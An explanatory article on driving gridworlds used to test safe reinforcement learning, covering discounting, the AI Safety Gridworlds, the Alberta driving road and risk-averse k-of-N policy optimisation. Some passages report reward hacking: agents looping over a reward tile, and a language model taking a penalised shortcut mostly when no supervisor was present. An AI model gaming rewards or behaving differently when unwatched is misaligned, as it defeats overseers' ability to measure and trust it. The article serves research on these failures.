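# Driving Gridworlds as Tests of Safe Reinforcement Learning

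## Gridworlds, speed and the meaning of safe behaviour

A driving gridworld is a small simulated road made of cells. At each time step, a program called the agent chooses whether its car speeds up, brakes, changes lane or carries on. Hitting a hazard, such as an obstacle, a wall or another car, causes harm. Researchers build these worlds to study safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error without doing damage. The worlds range from Racetrack, a grid with momentum and walls, to highway-env, a continuous road that researchers can reduce to lanes and speeds.

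### One car and one obstacle

Suppose a car in the left lane of a two-lane road moves two cells per step, and an obstacle stands in that lane three cells ahead. The agent gets +1 for every cell the car moves forward and −10 for hitting the obstacle. If the car cruises, the agent earns 2 in the first step, 2 − 10 = −8 in the second, when the car drives over the obstacle, and 2 in the third. If the car changes lane at once, which loses it one cell of progress, the agent earns 1, 2 and 2.

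The state is the situation the agent has to deal with (lane, speed, position of the obstacle). The action is its choice in that state, and the reward is the number that comes back. A policy is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set all this out in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where they define the agent's goal as the largest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

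$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cruising for three steps has a return of 2 − 7.2 + 1.62 = −3.58 and changing lane has a return of 1 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 4.42, so changing lane is better. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts, and cruising is better, with a return of 2 rather than 1. The returns are equal at $\gamma = 0.1$. The designer's choice of discount factor can therefore determine whether the better policy avoids a crash.

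The road is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include the car's speed in the state, because position alone doesn't determine where the car will be one step later. Under partial observability, the agent gets only some of the state and must infer the rest. For example, it has to choose a speed without seeing obstacles that already exist beyond the car's range of vision.

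Aleatoric uncertainty also needs to be distinguished from epistemic uncertainty. If each new row of road has a one-in-twenty chance of containing an obstacle, even an agent with perfect knowledge of the road can't predict the next one, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. If the agent has never met an obstacle and doesn't know how bad it is to hit one, its uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from missing knowledge that experience could supply. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a die. Before a roll, one is uncertain about the number and may also be uncertain whether the die is fair.

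In the example above, progress and harm go into one sum, so ten cells of road pay for one crash. A constrained MDP keeps them apart. The agent maximises its expected return, but harm counts as a separate cost $C$, and the expected total of that cost must stay under a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{t+1}\Big] \le d$$

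Mohammedalamen and colleagues object that somebody must then specify in advance which states or actions are safe, and that nobody can list every hazard of a realistic road. The objection seems right, but it applies equally to a penalty of −10, which somebody also had to specify.

### Why researchers test safety on grids

A grid is small enough to solve exactly. The textbook example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has 25 cells. The agent loses a point whenever it runs into the edge, and two special cells give rewards of +10 and +5 and move the agent elsewhere. For an agent that moves at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$, Sutton and Barto find the value of every cell (the expected return from there) by solving one linear equation per cell. Readers can check the result by hand. The centre cell's four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75, and nine tenths of that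 is about 0.7, the value of the centre. The +10 cell has a value of only 8.8 because it sends the agent to a place where it is likely to hit the edge. A similar calculation, using the maximum over the moves instead of the average, gives the best possible policy. A researcher can then compare a learning agent with the best possible behaviour in that world, not just with another agent.

Grids also make it easier to find out why an agent failed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, includes a grid with a flask of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random. Rainbow, a learning algorithm based on deep neural networks, drank the whisky. Its update rule, Q-learning, values an action as though the agent will act ideally afterwards, and an agent that acted ideally after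 the whisky would lose nothing by drinking it. When the researchers replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, Rainbow learned to walk round the flask. Because they had changed only the update rule, they knew it had caused the failure. Isolating a cause this clearly would be much harder in a simulator of city traffic.

Failing a gridworld safety test is much stronger evidence than passing one. Leike and colleagues call their environments minimal safety checks because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. They also write that a test suite can show that a problem is present but never that it is absent.

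### A score that the agent does not see

Many later papers also take their scoring method from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Its grids are at most ten cells by ten. In those with a goal cell, the agent earns 50 points for reaching it and loses one point per step. Besides this visible reward, every grid has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call it a robustness problem when the two functions agree and a specification problem when they differ.

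Their boat race is the clearest specification problem. The agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The performance function counts net clockwise motion. Both Rainbow and A2C, another deep learning algorithm of the time, learned to shuffle back and forth over one arrow. This earned a high reward without any net progress round the track, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded.

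Leike and colleagues address the objection that it is unfair to mark an agent on something it can't observe. They answer that designers often do write down the wrong reward, so a test should show what happens when an agent maximises that reward without restraint. This justifies the measurement, but it doesn't explain how an agent could discover the intended task from the reward alone. They leave that question open, suggesting general heuristics or human feedback as places to look.

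Researchers still score agents this way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids and describes their layout and mechanics to the agent, but not the safety aim. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text for language models. One grid has a shortcut across a tile. The visible reward deducts 30 points for crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of all episodes, while the hidden score deducts 30 points every time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The gap of 14.7 is close to the 15 points expected if an agent takes the shortcut once in every unsupervised episode.

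A hidden score can also make an agent look better than it is. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, scored 41.27 against an estimated maximum of about 40 on a grid that tests whether an agent avoids its own off-switch. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that the model had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

### The lava task

One of the robustness problems resembles what a driver faces on an unfamiliar road. The agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach the goal. In the test, the bridge is randomly placed one cell higher or lower than in training, and the agent has seen neither version before. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, explain that this small change has a large effect because the shortest path in training runs right beside the lava, and in the test the lava covers that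 path.

Leike and colleagues report that after a million training steps, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 in the test grid and A2C averaged −78.5, while a good run earns about +40. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Others pushed against the same wall until the episode ended after 100 steps, which lost them 100 points but harmed nobody. The averages don't show how often each of these happened, so they are an incomplete measure of safety.

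Leike and colleagues see two ways for an agent to pass. It can look where the lava is now and steer around it, or it can keep as far from the lava as the training grid allows, so that a small shift doesn't matter. Training on many different lava layouts would not count, because the test grid would no longer be unfamiliar.

Newer systems do not settle the matter, because they have been tested under a different comparison. Çağatan and Zhao gave the shifted grid to language models that had not been trained on the task, and limited episodes to 50 steps. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −6.54. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini moved up into the lava after wrongly concluding that it was below the safe gap. Smaller models that they trained directly on the task learned to do it well. Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift*, a maintained version of the task, keeps the original comparison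 by training an agent on one layout and testing it on the other. However, falling into the lava earns zero, the same as running out of time, so the reward includes no extra penalty for the harm.

### What a road adds

In all these grids, an action moves the agent by one cell, so an agent about to enter lava is right next to it and can stay out by choosing a different action. But if a car has speed and braking reduces it by one unit per step, a fast car covers several more cells before it stops, so it has to act to prevent a crash while the hazard is still some way off. This also makes learning harder, because the penalty for a mistake, such as accelerating once too often, arrives several steps later and is discounted. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of its full value.

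A car with a free lane beside it can go round an obstacle without stopping, and sometimes that is the only way left to avoid it. In the driving gridworld that Mohammedalamen and colleagues built at the University of Alberta, a car must be moving to change lanes, so one that has braked to a halt cannot avoid an obstacle this way. No single action is the safe one in every state, and a designer who simply rewarded braking would reward the wrong action in some states.

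A safe speed also depends on how far the agent can see. If it sees two rows ahead but moves three rows in one step, it enters a row it had no chance to check, which is called overdriving. However good its policy, it can't react to an obstacle in that third row. On the Alberta road, the top speed is one unit above the vision range, so the agent can overdrive, which makes its choice of speed worth measuring.

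Driving gridworlds leave out much of real driving. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto ask at which level to describe driving: muscle twitches, the pedals and the wheel, the torque on the tyres, or the choice of where to go. Driving gridworlds mostly represent it by lane and speed. The agent still chooses how fast to go, but there are no skids or clumsy steering unless the designer adds them as random events.

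### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" for several properties, and an agent can have one without the others. The simplest is crashing rarely under known conditions, which can be measured by training the agent and then counting its crashes on the same kind of road. The main difficulty is that obstacles may appear at random, but the agent can learn how likely they are during training. An ordinary penalty for crashing may be enough. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, gives its agent +50 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, and then tests the effect of adding a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them.

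Requiring few crashes during learning is stricter than requiring a safe final policy. In another of the DeepMind gridworlds, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, and at every step it receives its distance to the nearest water cell. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow and A2C both solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm had any means of using the distance. Such failures are harmless in a simulator but would rule out the method for a car that learns on a real street. Some recent work therefore measures safety during learning separately. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) plots the probability of entering an unsafe state both during training and for the final policy, which reduces it to zero in the paper's gridworld. *Computationally efficient safe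 exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives every cell a reward and a safety value, both unknown at the start, so the agent has to find out where it may go as it moves.

The lava task tests caution in unfamiliar conditions, which Rainbow and A2C lacked. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. The road looks different and is more slippery, and a sensible driver slows down before knowing how slippery it is. This uncertainty is epistemic, so a method that guards only against bad luck with known odds doesn't address it. Caution is also the hardest property to score. Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no reward on their unfamiliar road and judge the agent by how it drives.

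A parked car would meet all three criteria, so any measure of safety needs to be paired with a measure of progress. The DeepMind performance functions combine the two, so an agent that does nothing can score below one that reaches its goal unsafely. The size of that gap depends on numbers the designer chose, as does the crash penalty in the two-lane example, which equals the reward for driving ten cells of road.

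## Road, vision, actions and rewards in the driving gridworld

The Alberta road is the last and hardest task in *Learning to Be Cautious*, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues first posted in 2021 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025. On the road, the agent makes a series of choices and its speed restricts what it can do next, whereas in the other tasks it looks at a picture and makes one choice. Morrill (2022) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, that he wrote the code for the road with some help from an undergraduate, Fatima Davelouis Gallardo.

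The rules are simple enough to work through by hand, but some of their consequences are easy to miss. For example, when the car is moving at speed 2, braking never prevents a collision with an obstacle that the agent can already see.

### What the agent sees

At each step the agent receives a picture with five columns. The second and third columns are the lanes of the road, and the first and fourth are off-road. The fifth is a speedometer showing a speed from 0 to 3, which the agent couldn't tell from the other four columns alone.

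The car stays on the bottom row while the road scrolls down towards it, and the height of the picture represents how far ahead the driver can see. Mohammedalamen and colleagues set this vision range to two and remark that the top speed of 3 lets the car overdrive its vision by one unit. The calculations below therefore assume a picture of three rows, with two rows ahead of the car's own.

Obstacles appear at random on the stretch of road that scrolls into view when the car moves forward. Each half of the picture (one lane and the off-road column beside it) can hold only one obstacle at a time. Obstacles can therefore block both lanes at once, but the off-road column next to a blocked lane is always clear.

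This limit keeps the number of states small. On each half, the obstacle is either absent or in one of six cells, so there are 7 possibilities per half and 49 for both. With four speeds and four columns for the car, there are at most 784 states. If any of the twelve cells could hold an obstacle regardless of the others, there would be $2^{12} \times 16 = 65{,}536$ states.

With so few states, a researcher can calculate exactly how good a policy is. Mohammedalamen and colleagues did this by repeatedly updating the expected return of every action in every state until no value changed by more than a millionth. They ran 100 rounds of policy improvement, with 20 of these calculations in each round, in about three minutes on a desktop processor. Their learning algorithm requires this exact evaluation, so they needed a small road. They describe this requirement as a critical limitation.

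The limit on obstacles also helps the agent predict when a lane will stay clear. No second obstacle can arrive on the left half while one is visible there, so an agent that sees an obstacle in the left off-road column knows that the left lane will stay clear until that obstacle scrolls out of view. A real driver can't infer from debris in a ditch that the lane beside it is empty.

### Five actions and a delay

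The agent can accelerate, brake, cruise, or change lanes to the left or right. Accelerating raises the speed by one unit, braking lowers it by one, and cruising changes neither the speed nor the lane. In each step the car moves at the speed it already has, so accelerating or braking only affects the distance it covers in later steps. A car that brakes at speed 2 still moves two spaces in that step and one space in the next.

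A lane change moves the car one column sideways and reduces its forward movement by one space. At speed 3 the car moves two spaces forward as it changes lane, and at speed 1 it only moves sideways. A stationary car can't change lane, so an agent that has stopped behind an obstacle must spend two steps without moving forward. It accelerates to speed 1 in the first step, while the car stays where it is, and changes lane in the second.

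### Stopping distance and vision

Suppose the agent brakes at speed $v$ and keeps braking. The car moves $v$ spaces in the first step, $v-1$ in the next, and so on down to 1, after which it stands still. The total is

$$v + (v-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v+1)}{2},$$

which is 1 space from speed 1, 3 spaces from speed 2 and 6 spaces from speed 3. Written as $v^2/2 + v/2$, the formula has the same shape as the stopping distance of a real car, where one part grows with the square of the speed and another part, the distance covered before the brakes bite, grows with the speed itself.

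The agent sees only two rows ahead. The table shows how the agent can avoid an obstacle in its own lane, assuming that the other lane is free and that a car changing lanes moves sideways before it moves forward.

| Speed | Spaces covered before stopping | Obstacle one row ahead | Obstacle two rows ahead | Obstacle three rows ahead, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no danger | no danger | no danger |
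| 1 | 1 | change lane | brake or change lane | comes into view first |
| 2 | 3 | change lane | change lane | comes into view first |
| 3 | 6 | change lane | change lane | crash, unless the agent happens to change lane |

The car can stop for a visible obstacle only at speed 1 with the obstacle two rows ahead. At speeds 2 and 3, it reaches every visible row within the current step, before braking takes effect. Braking therefore doesn't reduce the crash penalty, which depends on the speed at impact. At these speeds, the agent can avoid a visible obstacle only by steering, and braking helps only if the agent does it before an obstacle appears.

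The delay in braking causes this. If braking took effect at once, the stopping distances would be 0, 1 and 3, and a car at speed 2 could stop for an obstacle two rows ahead. Because the designers added the delay, the agent has to slow down in advance as a precaution.

Speed 2 is safe only if the agent has a free lane to steer into, because a car at that speed needs three spaces to stop and the agent sees only two. If an obstacle blocks the other lane too, the agent must either crash or enter the off-road column. Drivers are commonly advised to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and on this road only speed 1 and standing still meet that standard.

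### Overdriving

At speed 3 the car can crash into an obstacle that the agent never had a chance to see, even when its lane looks clear. Suppose the car is in the left lane and both visible rows ahead are clear. The agent cruises, and the road scrolls down by three rows, which brings the first new row level with the car. If an obstacle has appeared in the left lane of that row, the car hits it.

Braking in that step would have made no difference, since the car would still have moved three spaces. Changing lanes would have avoided the crash, because the car would then have covered only the two rows the agent could see. But the agent had no reason to change lanes when both rows were clear. If the agent made a mistake, it did so earlier, when it accelerated from 2 to 3 or failed to slow down again.

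At speed 2, a crash on a road with a free lane is a steering error. At speed 3, the agent can crash even with perfect steering, so it has to decide whether the extra progress is worth the risk. Speed is a coarse indicator of caution here because the agent overdrives at only one of the four speeds, and only by a single row.

### What the rewards add up to

The agent should drive as far as possible, and there is no destination. It receives +1 for each space the car moves forward and −2 for each off-road space it drives over. Hitting an obstacle subtracts twice the car's current speed from the reward. A crash at speed 3 subtracts 6, but the car still earns 3 for the spaces it covered, so the total reward for that step is −3.

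The reward function gives the same value, $v - 2v = -v$, to a step at speed $v$ with one crash on the road and to a step spent entirely off-road without a crash. Hitting an obstacle while driving off-road is worse, at $-3v$, or −9 at top speed.

With these numbers, when obstacles block both lanes side by side, the best policy is to drive slowly over one of them. At speed 1 this incurs a penalty of 2. Going round means driving over at least two off-road spaces, one level with the obstacle and one beyond it, for a penalty of at least 4. Waiting earns nothing and would never end, because no rule makes an obstacle move. Driving over the obstacle would be sensible if it were a cardboard box but terrible if it were a person, and the reward function doesn't distinguish between them.

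At every speed, dodging an obstacle into a free lane earns more than hitting it. A lane change at speed $v$ earns $v-1$, while driving into the obstacle earns $-v$, so dodging is better by $2v-1$. Choosing how fast to drive before anything has appeared is harder.

### When speeding pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the car hits an obstacle in a given step. The car earns $v$ for its progress and loses $2v$ with probability $p$, so the expected reward is

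$$v - 2vp = v(1-2p).$$

Suppose that driving at speed 2 avoids every crash. Each step is then worth 2. Driving at speed 3 is worth more whenever $3(1-2p) > 2$, which gives

$$p < \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The break-even crash probability at speed 3 is one in six per step. Six steps at speed 2 cover 12 spaces and earn 12. Six steps at speed 3 cover 18 spaces, and one crash subtracts 6, which also leaves 12. An agent that knows the odds and maximises its reward will therefore choose speed 3 if it crashes once in every seven steps, even though it could avoid crashing altogether.

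Mohammedalamen and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99, but discounting doesn't change the result. Each speed's expected reward stays the same from step to step, so discounting scales both totals equally.

The comparison depends mostly on the assumption that the car never crashes at speed 2. This requires that a lane is free whenever the agent needs one and that the car moves sideways before it moves forward. If the car moved forward first, it would hit an obstacle directly in front of it even while changing lanes at speed 2. If speed 2 has a crash chance of $q$ instead of zero, the comparison becomes $3(1-2p) > 2(1-2q)$ and the break-even point rises to $1/6 + 2q/3$, which reduces the advantage of driving slowly.

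The calculation also assumes that an agent at speed 3 dodges every obstacle it can see, so $p$ is only the chance of an obstacle in the one unseen row of its lane. It assumes this chance is the same in every step. At either speed, a dodge loses the agent one space and a step brings two new rows into view ahead of the car. The agent therefore has to dodge about equally often at both speeds, and the lost spaces roughly cancel out.

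Whether speed 3 is the better choice on the Alberta road depends on how often obstacles arrive, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues give no arrival probability in their description of the road. This matters less for their main experiment, because they put obstacles in the lanes only after training. During training, the chance of crashing on the road was zero, so top speed was the correct choice.

The break-even crash chance of 1/6 depends on the size of the penalty and on making it proportional to speed. If the penalty were $c$ times the speed instead of twice the speed, the break-even point would be $1/(3c)$, so the designer would need $c \approx 333$ to lower it to one crash in a thousand steps. Making the penalty proportional to speed already lowers the break-even point. With a flat penalty of 2 for any crash, speed 3 would be worthwhile up to a crash chance of 1/2.

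The other choice is that the drive continues after a crash. The rules attach no consequence to a collision except the penalty, so the car rolls over the obstacle and carries on. Suppose instead that a crash ended the drive and all later reward with it. At speed 2 without crashes, the discounted return is $2/(1-0.99) = 200$. At speed 3 the return $V$ would satisfy

$$V = 3(1-2p) + 0.99\,(1-p)\,V,$$

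and setting $V = 200$ gives $p = 1/204$. The reward per space and the penalty are the same as before, but the break-even crash probability has fallen from about 17% to about half a percent.

An endless drive helps with measurement because the agent can't protect its score by finishing early, and researchers can compare policies by how fast they drive and how often they crash over the long run. But it also removes the main reason real drivers fear a crash, which is that they can't carry on as though nothing had happened.

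### Why the road is an ordinary MDP

On the Alberta road, an agent that can't see past the second row still has full observability, because no road exists beyond that row. Each new stretch is created when it scrolls into the picture, and only then does chance decide whether it contains an obstacle. Apart from chance, the picture holds everything that affects what comes next, so it is the complete state of an ordinary MDP.

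For independent obstacles, random arrival is equivalent to hidden placement, so one could object that the distinction is only a matter of bookkeeping. If a designer placed obstacles independently along the whole road in advance and hid all but the nearest two rows, the agent would not know about obstacles that already existed. But its chance of meeting one in the third row would be the same as under random arrival, and nothing it had seen earlier would improve its guess, so it should drive in exactly the same way.

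A driver needs memory when something it has seen is a clue to something it can't see. A traffic cone suggests more cones round the bend. A child who has just walked behind a parked van is still there, so the driver needs to remember the child. On the Alberta road, an obstacle leaves the agent's view only when the car has passed it, so the agent never needs a memory. In POSGGym's Driving environment, by contrast, several drivers share a grid and each sees only part of it, so there are cars out of sight.

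Treating unseen obstacles as arrivals lets the researchers calculate returns state by state. If hidden obstacles depended on one another, the agent would have to track the probability of each possible arrangement, and the number of arrangements grows quickly. But the simplification also removes inference about what is hidden, which is a large part of careful driving.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compute the agent's policy using the true transition probabilities, even on the unfamiliar road, so the agent knows how the road works and is uncertain only about rewards. They call this a strong assumption that most practical applications would have to relax. Their gridworld can represent a driver who doesn't know how bad it is to hit something unfamiliar, but it can't represent the uncertainty in their snow example, where the driver doesn't know how slippery the road is.

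The two versions of the paper don't fully agree on the role of chance. In the 2025 version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues say they left out several rival methods, including some that learn the whole distribution of returns, because their environments are deterministic and fully observable and so contain no aleatoric uncertainty. The road is fully observable, and the rewards are deterministic because they depend only on the pictures before and after a step. But in the 2021 version they state that obstacles appear at random, and they average over the possible next pictures when they estimate the reward of an action.

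The road therefore contains aleatoric uncertainty, which makes overdriving dangerous at speed 3. A method that guards against bad luck might well slow down on a road where it had already learned the penalty for crashing. A comparison with such a method would have shown how much of a driver's caution comes from known risks and how much from lack of knowledge.

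## How agents in the driving gridworld meet unfamiliar obstacles

### The same road with obstacles in new places

Mohammedalamen and colleagues built two versions of the Alberta road. Obstacles appear only in the off-road columns in the familiar world, but they can also appear in the lanes in the novel world. In both, the car handles the same way and the agent sees two rows ahead.

The agent learns about rewards only in the familiar world. In the novel world it gets no reward signal, and its policy stays fixed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this train-and-deploy and chose it because they consider it the most common approach for current AI systems. They test how an agent drives in the novel world before it has had any feedback there, not how quickly it would learn from its first crash.

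Most states in the novel world are unfamiliar in this sense. If the picture has three rows, each half has either no off-road obstacle or one in any of three cells, which gives 16 arrangements. With four speeds and four columns for the car, there are 256 familiar states, compared with at most 784 states in the novel world. About two thirds of the states in the novel world therefore contain at least one obstacle in a lane.

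The researchers train the agent on a complete list of the possible steps from one familiar state to the next, each with its reward, so the agent doesn't have to explore by driving around. The list includes every way of hitting an obstacle off the road, which a good driver would hardly ever do, but no steps that involve an obstacle in a lane.

### One missing number

Suppose the car cruises at speed 3 and stays in its column. The rewards for that step are:

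| | No obstacle hit | One obstacle hit |
|---|---|---|
| On the road | 3 | never observed |
| Off the road | −3 | −9 |

The agent loses 6 points when it hits an obstacle off the road. The missing number is 3 − 6 = −3 if this penalty applies everywhere, and 3 if it applies only off the road. Both rules fit every observation from the familiar world, so collecting more data there wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

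A designer ordinarily extrapolates by training one neural network to predict rewards and then computing the best policy for its predictions. The network outputs a single number for the missing entry, without marking it as a guess, though the other three entries are well supported. In the familiar world, the reward for cruising on the road always equaled the speed. If the output for the missing entry is near 3, the best policy is to drive at full speed straight over any obstacle, because the predictions include no penalty for doing so.

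Another network might output −3 for the same entry, and its best policy would avoid the obstacle. The random starting weights can affect which network the designer gets, and checking the network against familiar data won't reveal the difference.

### Two thousand guesses at the reward

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks instead of one. Each network starts from its own random weights and gets the familiar examples in its own random order. All of them learn to predict familiar rewards, but their predictions can differ for obstacles in lanes. The researchers treat the collection, called an ensemble, as the agent's belief about the reward function. If 100 of the 2,000 networks predicted a penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road, the agent would in effect assign that penalty a probability of 5%.

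This is used in place of full Bayesian inference, which would start from an explicit prior and is usually too hard to compute for this kind of data. Here the prior is implicit in the network's structure and the way it learns. A figure of 5% would describe how often such networks generalise in a certain way, which may not match how often obstacles on real roads are harmful.

The researchers split the picture into four layers before giving it to the networks. The layers mark the positions of the pavement, the off-road cells, the car and the obstacles. Each network then passes two-by-two-cell filters over these layers, using the same weights at every position. This probably makes it easier for a network to apply a penalty learned in one column to another, since the car and an obstacle form the same local pattern in both. Later parts of the network can still treat the columns differently, so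 the networks can still disagree.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that their method uses no task-specific safety information. This is true in that nobody told the agent that obstacles in lanes are dangerous. But someone chose to give obstacles their own layer, and a network that had to learn this category from colours might generalise less readily.

### Averaging the worst few models

A belief alone doesn't make an agent cautious. An agent that maximised its average reward over all 2,000 networks would ignore a small minority that predicted harm. The method therefore uses k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation (k-of-N CFR), which gives that minority more weight.

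Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, introduced the k-of-N measure in 2012. Their motivation was that the policy with the highest expected reward may also carry a risk of intolerably poor performance, and that one might accept a lower expectation to reduce this risk. The designer picks two numbers, $k$ and $N$, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It draws $N$ reward models at random from the belief.
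2. It calculates the expected return of the current policy under each of them.
3. It averages the $k$ models with the lowest returns into a single reward function.
4. It changes the policy so as to do better under that reward function.

The models' ranking depends on the current policy. While the car still drives over obstacles, models that predict a penalty for this rank among the worst and influence the next update. Once the policy avoids obstacles, those models no longer give it a low return, and the ranking depends on other differences between the models.

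The fourth step uses regret matching, a learning rule from game theory. The regret of an action in a state is the return that the agent would have got by taking it there, minus the return of the current policy from that state. The algorithm adds up these regrets over the iterations and gives each action a probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max(0, R(s,a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R(s,b))}$$

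In a one-step example, a car is moving at speed 3 with a visible obstacle in its lane and the other lane free. The agent can cruise over the obstacle or change lane, and it initially chooses each with probability one half. Changing lane earns 2. If the worst model in the sample predicts a penalty, cruising earns −3, so the policy's average reward is −0.5 and the regrets are −2.5 for cruising and +2.5 for changing lane. The next policy then always changes lane.

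If no model in the sample predicts a penalty, cruising earns 3 and the average is 2.5, so the regrets are only +0.5 for cruising and −0.5 for changing lane. When the agent starts from even odds, one sample that includes a pessimistic model changes the total regrets as much as five samples without one.

### Conditional value at risk

The k-of-N measure approximates a standard measure of risk called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a quantity $X$ and a share $\alpha$, CVaR is the average of $X$ over the worst $\alpha$ of its outcomes:

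$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le x_\alpha\,]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the threshold below which $X$ falls with probability $\alpha$. If several outcomes tie at the threshold, the definition includes just enough of them to bring the total probability to $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, the measure is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches the worst case.

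On the Alberta road, $X$ is the policy's expected return under a reward model drawn from the belief, so the worst outcomes come from the reward models under which the policy does worst. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) also take CVaR over models, and point out that it accounts for the tail and is a lower bound on the percentile criterion. The percentile criterion depends only on the threshold $x_\alpha$, so a policy can look acceptable by it even if the policy's expected return is disastrous under the models that fall below the threshold.

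As $N$ grows with $k/N$ held fixed, the k-of-N measure approaches CVaR at the share $k/N$. A 1-of-20 policy therefore roughly maximises its average return over the worst 5% of models. With samples as small as 20, the approximation is quite loose. Suppose that exactly 5% of the models predict a penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road. The worst 5% would then consist entirely of such models. But a random sample of 20 contains at least one of them with a probability of only

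$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

so the 1-of-20 rule gives them a weight of 64% instead of 100%. The same calculation for other values of $k$ shows how the rule decides between cruising over the obstacle and changing lane, which earns 2 under every model.

| Rule | Average weight of the models that predict a penalty | Expected reward for cruising over the obstacle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
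| 1-of-20 | 64% | −0.85 | change lane |
| 2-of-20 | 45% | 0.28 | change lane |
| 4-of-20 | 25% | 1.50 | change lane |
| 5-of-20 | 20% | 1.80 | change lane |
| 10-of-20 | 10% | 2.40 | cruise |
| 20-of-20 | 5% | 2.70 | cruise |

The 5% figure is invented and the example looks only one step ahead, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the experiment's results. The agent's choice switches when the weight passes one sixth, which is also the break-even crash probability at speed 3, because in both cases the agent weighs a chance of losing 6 points against a certain loss of 1.

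In the same example, changing lane becomes the better choice under the 1-of-20 rule when only about 18 of 2,000 models (0.9%) predict a penalty. Under the 20-of-20 rule, which is a plain average, the threshold is about 333 models.

The algorithm doesn't protect the agent against bad luck, because it uses each model's expected return, which averages over lucky and unlucky drives. The 1-of-20 and 20-of-20 agents differ only because the models assign different penalties to a crash. If all 2,000 models assigned the same penalty, both agents would be solving the same problem, and both would drive at top speed if unseen obstacles were rare enough.

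### The experiment and its result

Mohammedalamen and colleagues set $N$ to 20 and tried $k$ values of 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and they kept the last policy. They trained 2,000 models so that each iteration could use 20 new ones.

Training each network took about 25 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, so the whole ensemble took 833 hours of processor time. All 30 runs of k-of-N CFR, five for each value of $k$, took only about 100 minutes in total.

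In the novel world, the policies with a lower $k$ drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The policies that weren't robust almost always drove at full speed, as they did in the familiar world. Mohammedalamen and colleagues present these results in a chart and describe the ordering in words, but don't give a table of values.

They explain this by the mechanism above. In the familiar data, driving fast on the road clearly earns reward, and there is no clear signal that hitting an obstacle there is bad, so averaging over the models favours speed. But some of the models extend the off-road penalty to the road, and a robust policy has to do reasonably well under those too. Driving slowly also limits the worst-case loss, because the off-road penalty grows with speed.

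The cautious policies probably didn't avoid every obstacle. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write in the 2021 version of the paper that the agent learns to avoid collisions "altogether", but the 2025 version omits that word. A few slow collisions wouldn't be a flaw in a policy, because driving slowly over an obstacle is the best choice under the ordinary rewards when both lanes are blocked.

### How much the slower driving proves

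The ordering is good evidence that lowering $k$ changes how the car drives, but it is harder to say whether the car drives better. Speed 3 is still worthwhile when the crash probability is below the break-even point of one in six, and we can't tell whether the novel road meets that condition without knowing how often obstacles arrive. A 20-of-20 policy that drives at full speed might be reckless, or it might be driving at the right speed for the wrong reason.

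Collisions are a better test, because an agent that expects a penalty has a reason to steer around every obstacle it can see. But the researchers weight their statistics by discounted time steps, so the collision frequency is a rate per step. In one step, a car at speed 1 passes a third as many rows as a car at speed 3. Even if neither car steered, the slower one would hit roughly a third as many obstacles per step, and at a lower speed. Slow driving alone could produce all three differences. Counting collisions per space driven would separate the effect of steering from the effect of speed.

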